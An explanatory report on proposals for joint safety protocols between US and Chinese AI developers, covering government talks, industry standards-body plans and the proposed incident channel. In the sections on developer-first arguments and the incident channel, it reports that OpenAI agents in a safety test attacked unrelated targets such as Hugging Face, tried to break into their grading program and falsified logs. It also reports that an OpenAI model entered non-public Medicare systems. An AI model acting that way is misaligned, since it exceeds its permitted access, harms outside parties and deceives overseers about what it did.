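# Joint safety protocols between US and Chinese AI developers as a first step to global rules

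## What a joint safety protocol is and where US-China contacts stand

A joint safety protocol is a written procedure that several AI developers agree to follow. It covers what they test their models for, which results require them to stop or add safeguards, and what they report to one another. A developer, or lab, is a company or institute that trains its own advanced models, such as OpenAI in the United States or DeepSeek in China.

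US and Chinese companies make the world's most powerful models, so any worldwide safety regime would have to cover both countries. Under one proposal, developers would first agree on protocols for testing, incident reporting and limits, and governments would later turn these into international rules. People who want international rules disagree about whether developers should go first, and some think American developers should share no protocol with Chinese ones.

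### A worked example

AI help with biological weapons is a convenient example because both governments have reason to fear it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists it among the risks of shared concern. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, told the UN Security Council that states should start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make these weapons (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

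Suppose that Anthropic and Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, signed a protocol on that danger alone. They would first have to agree on an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. They might give every new model the same set of practical laboratory questions, which a trained virologist can answer from experience but a beginner cannot look up. A more expensive version gives some beginners the model and others only a search engine, then compares how well the two groups do. A model that refuses every question scores zero even if it learned all the answers in training, so the protocol would have to say whether testers may switch off the refusals. It would also have to set how many attempts the model gets and which tools it can use, since these affect the score too.

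The protocol next sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it requires added safeguards or a halt. The two companies might set it at the score of an average working virologist. A company can release a model that scores below the threshold as it likes. If a model scores higher, the required response is to hold it back until its filters have withstood, say, two hundred hours of attack by outside testers.

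The company then tells the other signatory, perhaps within ten days, that a model crossed the threshold and what safeguards the company added. The notice leaves out the questions, the answers and the techniques used to elicit the ability from the model, since those would help a weapon-maker and possibly a competitor. It differs from an incident report, which describes harm or a near miss that an AI system has caused. A full protocol would probably require both. It would also need a way for each company to verify that the other ran the test and reported the score truthfully.

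Four other instruments could contain the same test and threshold, but they differ in who writes them and what happens to a company that ignores them.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | One developer | That developer, which can rewrite it | Public criticism; penalties where a law obliges developers to keep to their frameworks |
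| Joint safety protocol | Several developers together | The developers that sign | Loss of trust, expulsion, or whatever penalty the signatories agreed |
| Technical standard | A standards body, usually with industry experts | Nobody, until a law, contract or regulator requires it | Loss of certification, where certification exists |
| Law | One state | Everyone within its jurisdiction | Fines, orders or prosecution |
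| Treaty | States | The states that join; companies only through national law | Protest, countermeasures or a dispute procedure |

These arrangements can overlap in practice, since a regulator can copy a protocol's threshold into law and a standards body can adopt its test. The differences still matter to a company working out what it has promised. Anthropic could put everything in the example into its own framework this week and rewrite it the next, and Moonshot would have no say and receive no report. A standard would specify how both companies should run and score the test without requiring either to hold a model back. A treaty would bind the two governments, and each would then normally need a domestic law to bind its own companies.

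### The developers on each side

The main US developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Those in China include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai (also called Zhipu). A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. As of early December 2026, the latest is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *AI #197*, part of thezvi's weekly commentary on the field. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, a study of American anxieties about losing the lead, that Chinese models have stayed months behind American ones on general benchmarks over the past year. If that gap persists, an American signatory would usually reach a dangerous capability first and would have to decide how much to tell a competitor about it.

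Most leading American models are closed: the developer runs them on servers it controls and sells access. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. There are exceptions, since OpenAI has published open-weight models and Alibaba keeps some of its own closed, but the difference matters for the example above. Anthropic can add a filter to a closed model the day after release, or withdraw the model. Moonshot cannot recall an open-weight model from people who have downloaded it, and they can remove its safeguards by training it further. The required response therefore achieves very little for an open-weight model unless it comes before release.

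Chinese developers, and some American ones, may not accept closed release as the safe default. Clément Delangue heads Hugging Face, the open-model platform that OpenAI's agents attacked in July. He told the Security Council that he worries less about powerful AI than about a few companies and countries controlling it. Roytburg adds that a few well-funded companies can most easily meet requirements for extensive testing and verification. That gives smaller developers in either country a commercial reason to distrust a protocol that OpenAI or Anthropic drafted.

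Relations between the likely signatories are also strained. On 8 September, three US government agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which can cheaply copy part of its ability. China called the accusation "groundless".

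### Official talks, 2024 to 2026

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track 1, and unofficial talks between experts or companies who do not speak for a state Track 2. The chronology here covers Track 1 talks.

The US government now says "super intelligence", or SI, where almost everyone else says AI. President Donald Trump introduced the term after posting that he disliked the word AI, and the White House said in September that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used it in that older sense in an essay of 22 November, which VOA, the US government's broadcaster, quoted alongside official statements using the new one. A US government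 statement about "SI incidents" therefore covers AI systems of any kind, including those already in use.

American and Chinese officials held their first governmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but they issued no joint statement and held no second round. The main exception to two years of official silence came in November 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* recalled that precedent this November. When Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the two sides discussed an official AI dialogue but, according to Lim and Kok, did not formalise one.

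On 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work. Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only under that mechanism, since the Geneva talks came earlier. The same officials lead the AI talks and the tariff negotiations, so a trade dispute can easily affect the AI talks.

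**24 to 26 September 2026.** On the morning of his Washington summit with Xi, Trump wrote of super intelligence that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. The two governments nevertheless announced a dialogue and an incident channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their separate statements side by side. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange promised "by November 2026", and said the countries had agreed on "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel "for AI incidents". Apart from the name of the technology, the two passages nearly match. Neither defines "incident" or mentions companies,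 common tests or limits on models.

Beijing sought wider arrangements alongside the bilateral dialogue. Asked whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for global AI governance, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that China upholds the United Nations as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China had also launched its own body in July, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

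In a speech in New York on 10 November 2026, Bessent gave the fullest public American account of what the dialogue was for. He expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. His remark about testing is the closest either government's statements have come to the subject of a developer protocol, because developers do much of that testing themselves. But exchanging practices falls well short of agreeing on a threshold, and Bessent did not say that developers would take part.

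On **19 November 2026**, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, around the time of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The evidence for this understanding is thin, so it is safest to treat it as Bessent's report of a conversation. VOA noted that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quoted Xinhua's account, in which Xi said only that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz pointed out that the Chinese foreign ministry named no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's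 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would operate or who would monitor it. Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding covers how armed forces use AI, not what developers may release.

On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. The remark was still a change of tone from two months earlier, when Trump said he wanted to leave the technology where it was.

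### The position in early December 2026

The incident channel does not appear to be operating yet. Several people familiar with the discussions said in mid-November that it "has yet to become operational" and that communication still ran largely through direct contacts between senior officials, according to Daily Sabah's *Chip tensions loom over Trump-Xi summit amid AI safety push*. They did not explain the delay. There is no later report that the channel has opened.

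The two sides had confirmed the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, but no public account of the session or its results has followed. It may have taken place quietly. AI seems to have made little progress as a subject elsewhere. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) described a busy calendar of military contacts in November and a joint statement by the American, Chinese and Russian leaders, but did not list AI among the topics of either.

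There is also no sign that companies take part. Lim and Kok named private-sector involvement as a missing element in September, and nothing published since contradicts them. Trump took no formal business delegation to Shenzhen. Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI, was the main chief executive travelling with him, but no report connects Musk with the AI talks. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (24 November 2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, but neither government has adopted this outside suggestion.

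American and Chinese AI companies have no known joint safety protocol. They have no common test for biological or other dangerous capabilities, no shared threshold, and no arrangement for warning each other. An unreported private agreement could exist, though it would be surprising given the public accusations of theft. The closest known equivalent is a set of commitments that companies from both countries made around a summit in Seoul in May 2024, in which each company agreed to write its own framework.

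Relations have soured somewhat since Shenzhen. On 30 November, three US departments and agencies warned American firms of growing risks in China. China's commerce ministry replied the next day with a list of grievances, including US Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. If the ministry's account is accurate, the Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue for Washington, is also sanctioning companies that a joint protocol might need to include. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

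Three camps disagree about what developers should do in the meantime. Supporters of a developers-first route want companies in both countries to write the first protocols now and governments to build international rules on them. They argue that companies know their models best and can act before diplomats finish negotiating. Supporters of a governments-first route want Washington and Beijing to settle the terms before companies share anything, arguing that only states can give legal permission, enforce a promise and answer for national security. Opponents of any shared protocol want American developers to work on safety without their Chinese competitors. They expect cooperation to leak capabilities or slow the side that keeps its word, and they regard the American lead as better protection.

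## The case for developers writing the first protocols

Supporters of the developers-first route start by arguing that developers are the first to see the danger, because they can watch a model in training and internal tests long before a customer or regulator has access to it. Their main example is the July attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of one of OpenAI's safety tests. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

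An AI system's developer is not always the first to notice a problem with it. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the attack, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. But only OpenAI knew what task it had given the agents, which anyone writing a test to catch the same behaviour would need to know.

Supporters also say that lawmakers need engineers' help to write a usable rule. A statute might forbid releasing a model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon. Companies could not obey it and courts could not apply it until someone had chosen a test, a threshold score and the testing conditions, as in the virology example. These choices also become outdated. Once every new model gets a top score, the test no longer distinguishes between them, and a legislature cannot amend a statute every few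 months to keep up.

Companies can act sooner than legislatures. "Passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly," Amodei wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He concluded that companies should set standards together while legislators work on the law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, he had compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

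Developers also have a commercial motive for writing the protocols. In June an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no set procedure to follow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. With a protocol, even a strict one, both companies would have known in advance what they had to show.

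Under this argument, governments would adopt what companies have already tried. Demis Hassabis, writing as chief executive of Google DeepMind in July 2026, says in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that once a testing protocol has proved effective, "formalisation could quickly follow". Amodei tries the same method on a small scale in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. He proposes that American AI legislation rest on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace at the frontier. He then lists voluntary steps Anthropic has taken towards them and hopes to formalise. He notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed in September, advocated steps similar to one Anthropic had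 taken alone. Company practice can therefore enter a government text within weeks, although the accord is also voluntary.

A government that copies a company's rules also copies any weaknesses in them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects to the "race to the top", Amodei's term for using competition to spread good safety practice. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a practice, they tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in it. Zvi thinks the "top" is still badly inadequate, and that a company racing towards it also draws its rivals into a faster race for capability. Recruiting may not spread safety practices to China anyway, since few engineers are likely to be choosing between Anthropic and a laboratory in Beijing.

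All of this could be true of American companies and American law without bringing an international rule any closer. Beijing would have to accept the text of such a rule, and Chinese officials would have an obvious reason to distrust one that no Chinese developer had helped to write. The main proposals do little to address this problem.

### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis offers the most detailed design. He asks the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms under the oversight of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The brokerage industry funds FINRA, and the AI industry would provide most of the new body's money because the body would need highly paid specialists and a great deal of computing power.

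The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that met their thresholds would count as "frontier-class". Its developer would give the model to the body up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test for dangerous capabilities in cyber-attack, biology and other high-risk fields, and could also look for signs of deception or attempts to get round safeguards. After release, the developer and the body would deal with any critical vulnerabilities together. Taking part would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the American market. Hassabis adds that the body could, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs.

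He wants the tests revised perhaps every quarter to begin with. The labs would help design the early ones, but the body should eventually write tests that it keeps from the labs, so that they cannot tune their models to the questions. This is a sensible limit on the developers-first argument, since the companies' expertise is a reason to involve them at the start but also a reason to keep later tests from them.

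Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body working before the end of the year. *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* (Peers) lists OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella among those who praised the plan. Amodei wants to go further, with a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That article reports that Amodei, Hassabis and a third AI leader all want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach.

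Hassabis's framework could apply to frontier models, including Chinese ones, "no matter their country of origin or whether they are open or closed", and he calls it a starting point for shared international standards. But the essay doesn't say that Chinese developers would help write the tests. In the voluntary phase, DeepSeek would have to hand an unreleased model to an American body that works with American national laboratories, and it has no obvious reason to do so. In the compulsory phase, the pressure to comply would come from access to the American market. That might persuade a company that sells a service to American customers, but it would do less about an open-weight model that anyone can download from elsewhere. Hassabis warned Axios that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous capabilities.

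### OpenAI's position and the plan for SAFA

OpenAI seems to prefer government standards and to treat voluntary ones as a fallback if Washington does not act. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said the company would build voluntary standards "with or without government support". He has also called on the US government to establish formal safety standards and a regulatory body, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). On 21 September OpenAI asked Washington to lead a push for global technical standards, which *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes as covering AI systems that improve themselves.

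The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, an American technology news site. Stan says the draft failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, which is compatible with that account. 李 also reports, based on unnamed sources, that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. If that is right, the government chose to let the companies go first, at least within the United States.

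The result is a plan for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. The name and most of the details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, whose article *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says the three companies are proceeding "without government oversight" and hope to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Their plan is therefore still modeled on FINRA, but without a federal agency to supervise the new body.

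According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also specify what the labs must do to honour their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit independent auditors. SAFA could therefore write a joint safety protocol for three American companies.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to test increasingly complex models. They would add tests to CAISI's, but nobody has settled how to divide the work. The companies also haven't said what SAFA could do to a member that broke its rules. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry body whose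 founders included the same three companies and Microsoft, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new institution, which may not solve the problem.

As of early December 2026 there is no reliable report that SAFA has launched. On its founders' own timetable it is not yet late.

Companies have meanwhile supported looser texts. On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch of the Dumfries House Principles, a voluntary set sponsored by King Charles III, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). One principle is that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Their sponsors did not design the principles to shape later regulation, and as far as The National describes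 them, they contain no test or threshold, so a government would find little in them to adopt.

### What Amodei proposes for China

Amodei's September essay sets out three steps. Companies would take the first two, neither of which mentions Chinese developers. In the first, each frontier company gives outside evaluators access to its offices and systems. In the second, companies "within democratic countries" agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government support where antitrust law is an obstacle. Only the third step involves China, as the United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order and that some may be much harder than others.

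That third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. The third level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei compares this limit to SALT, the Cold War talks in which the US and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. So he accepts that a deal with China could eventually be far-reaching, but he expects governments to make it.

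He also wants to keep China behind while they negotiate. The Indian Express reports that he supports restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. In *Part 2* he sums up the China step as pursuing coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he applauds the White House in a footnote for establishing the incident hotline.

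Critics see a conflict between these two aims. The New Indian Express column uses a mathematical model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The model has two players in a race, and four things vary: the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of the technology, and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Depending on those values, the players land in one of four situations:

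- **Safe Harmony:** both pause.
- **Preemption:** both race.
- **Trust:** both would like to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up.

The column says Amodei's essay assumes the last of these, since he expects China to take advantage of any pause and wants export controls to prevent that. But in the model, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought. Cutting its chip supply does not have that effect, though a shared incident report might. An engineer at Moonshot who read a detailed account of agents attacking outside computers could reasonably become more worried about the next training run. By the column's count, the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. The model is a simplification with a chosen set of variables,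 but on this point it favours the developers-first case over Amodei's plan.

Others question whether a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it and never explains how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination.

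On 23 September, Amodei proposed his own sequence of steps to the UN Security Council. States would start with small agreements such as the biological weapons ban, then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and then build a global alert system, Roytburg reports. At the same meeting, Altman called for fast, shared incident reporting and said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

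Within days, Washington and Beijing started from the opposite end of Amodei's sequence, announcing a channel for incident alerts with no public agreement on a ban and no means of verification. An alert channel may be easier to start with because neither side has to give anything up to join it. The advantage of Amodei's order is that a government receiving an alert would already have some way to judge whether to believe it. But he was asking governments to act, and he did not propose that Anthropic begin by signing an agreement with a Chinese company.

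### Where Chinese developers would fit

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which shares its name with Amodei's plan, called for international pacing, according to *How to pace the US frontier* by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Pacing means controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability. The group had earlier published a plan that put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but it now thinks it may be good to start at home and expand outwards. One reason it gives is that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. This supports acting at home before abroad, but the group's starting point is domestic regulation, and it does not say that companies should write the rules.

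In November six governments and ten AI companies signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

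| Proposal | Chinese developers' place in it | How they could come in |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | It could test their models, but they have no stated role in writing the tests | Their models reach the frontier benchmarks |
| SAFA | None reported | Its founders have not decided the membership rules |
| OpenAI's call for US-led global standards | Only implied, by the word "global" | China accepts standards that Washington leads |
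| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Only implied, by the call for international pacing | Countries agree on a pace |
| Amodei's three steps | Outside the company steps, which cover democracies | Governments reach a deal with Beijing |
| Paris call | BetaKit names no Chinese signatory | They sign, since it remains open |

None of these proposals would have American and Chinese developers write a protocol together. Hassabis comes closest to including the Chinese companies, but only as candidates for an American test.

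Direct arguments for an agreement between US and Chinese labs are hard to find. The closest is a post on the AI Impacts blog, whose writer asks what really stops Altman, Elon Musk, Hassabis and Amodei from agreeing a mutual pause, since all four say that AI poses a huge risk. The writer thinks they could work out verification and win over the other people they needed, including China's leader, Xi Jinping, and asks whether any of them can contact him directly. This is a fair challenge to executives who present the race as beyond their control. But the post does not suggest that they approach Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

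On the Chinese side, Fudan University in Shanghai has published an analysis of what it describes as an earlier public call by Anthropic for a global pause. According to the analysis, the response from the public and the industry fell short of what the company expected. The analysis does not propose a protocol. Somebody may well have made the case for one in Chinese or at a private meeting, but it has had no visible influence on the main proposals.

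The official American objection is that China would not reciprocate. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said on 8 September, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. The think tank replies that the administration should at least try to discuss pacing with Beijing. A protocol on testing and incident reports would require much less than a pause, so companies might be able to agree on one even if Bessent is right that China won't pause.

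### The "cartel" charge

On 13 September Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but wrote in a blog post quoted by The Straits Times that the real argument is about who drafts the rules, who has a say in them and whom they protect.

He can cite SAFA, whose three founders would pay for a body that decides which models need testing and what the tests contain. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear a new barrier to entry, with makers of open models shut out of the drafting. The plan would leave Meta and most open-model developers out of the first round of evaluations, but if their models became capable enough, they might later have to follow standards written by their competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic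 is currently winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks an unchecked race between AI companies is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but he questions whether the companies should police themselves.

Hassabis's July essay already contained a partial reply. It reserves places on the board for independent experts and open-source representatives, and Axios reports that he wants independents in the majority. Start-ups and universities whose models fall below the frontier would be exempt, and any organisation could earn the frontier label by building a model that met the benchmarks. Amodei writes that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when critics accused it of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests.

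The exemption is a good answer to the fear that testing costs would overwhelm small companies, but it does not resolve Gomez's concern about who writes the rules. Hassabis relied on an independent board and a federal overseer to address that concern. SAFA's founders have dropped the overseer and have yet to announce a board. Gomez seems to have meant what he said about guardrails, since Cohere signed the Paris call in November alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Cohere distrusts a club of three, but it apparently accepted a text backed by several governments and smaller companies.

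Chinese critics make a similar complaint. Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described Amodei's essay as an attempt to curb China's AI development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Moonshot would have the same reason as Gomez to distrust an American protocol. It would also have a second reason, because its partner in the biological weapons example is Anthropic, whose head, Amodei, is campaigning to restrict the chips Moonshot can buy.

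## The case for governments going first

Even if Moonshot put those doubts aside and signed the biological weapons protocol with Anthropic, supporters of the governments-first route think the protocol would soon run into trouble, because so much would depend on people who had not signed. Either government could forbid its own company to send the next notice. Neither company could promise that the other country's intelligence services would not obtain a notice, or that officials would not treat an admission of danger as grounds for a new restriction. Moonshot would also be sending regular reports to an American competitor, which would be rash without Beijing's consent.

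Incidents that cross a border are even harder to handle. In an article quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thinks it is unclear how one government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A message from Anthropic to Moonshot would hardly be enough, because the officials deciding how to react would want an assurance from someone who could speak for the other state and order the company to stop. Developers have no good answer to this argument, but it concerns emergencies, and much of a protocol, such as the choice of a virology test, has little to do with them.

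Few of these supporters argue directly against company protocols. Most assume that states will negotiate, so readers have to infer the case for governments going first from the jobs these supporters give them.

### "Political space"

Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, offers the least demanding American version of this argument. In ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), published a week before the Washington summit, she said that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible but that Trump and Xi "just need to create political space" by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. The idea seems to be that this would protect people at lower levels. An American official or OpenAI engineer who discusses test methods with a Chinese counterpart risks being accused of helping a competitor,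 and could defend the conversation more easily once the two presidents had called the danger a shared one.

By that standard the leaders have done much of what Sacks asked, though not very firmly. Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that having at least minimal safeguards was positive, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. When reporters asked what that would mean, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions. He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. A cautious official could conclude that talking to the Chinese side is acceptable now but may not be next month.

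Other advocates want something more durable than a favourable mood. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall describe some of the institute's quiet preparatory work in Shanghai and Beijing, where they tested frameworks, built relationships and looked for common ground on the loss of control over AI. Both men are former US security officials, and they regard such unofficial contacts as a foundation for government talks. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, makes a related argument in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. He does not apologise for having worked to preserve the American lead, but he thinks diplomacy is essential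 precisely because the competition is so intense.

The most practical design is a standing dialogue with a narrow agenda, which Godek and Elmgren recommend in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They draw on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces meet regularly to discuss how to avoid accidents at sea and in the air. They think Washington and Beijing can keep such talks going if the meetings are regular, the scope stays small and each side finds them useful.

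Expectations are modest even among people who favour the talks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. If he is right, governments will not agree on a common test for a long time. But the same limits may also prevent an agreement between Anthropic and Moonshot.

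### How the incident channel would work

The incident channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed to build, but neither has published a design. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group who specialises in China and technology policy, has described to VOA what it would need. A real case helps to show how its parts would fit together, if we suppose that the service involved had been Chinese instead of Australian. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service that were not open to the public. OpenAI reported no evidence of access to individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

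OpenAI would first have to notice the intrusion, and it might be slow to do so. In July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Those agents had also tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA, citing Reuters. China's health authorities could therefore find the intruder before OpenAI did, and they would see only an intrusion from American servers.

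Once OpenAI knew of a serious incident, it would have to tell Washington before Washington could notify Beijing. Triolo says both governments need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents before they can agree on when to notify each other. The closest US federal arrangement is a voluntary review of models before release. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* reports that companies can submit a model up to 30 days ahead, but calls the process opaque because the administration has not publicised which models are eligible or how the review works. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, officials told a handful of firms that they would not publish the framework, and some in the industry fear that other companies will not take part in something they know so little about.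 State laws and general cybersecurity rules may require developers to report some incidents, but neither Washington nor Beijing has announced a reporting requirement designed to provide information for notifications between the two governments.

Washington would next have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to pass on. It probably would be by Triolo's test, since he sees an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country as a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an unintended AI cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. The Medicare case would probably fall short of that standard. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* would also cover the theft of a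 frontier model by a group that no state controls. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted by The Straits Times, wonders whether a market crash might count.

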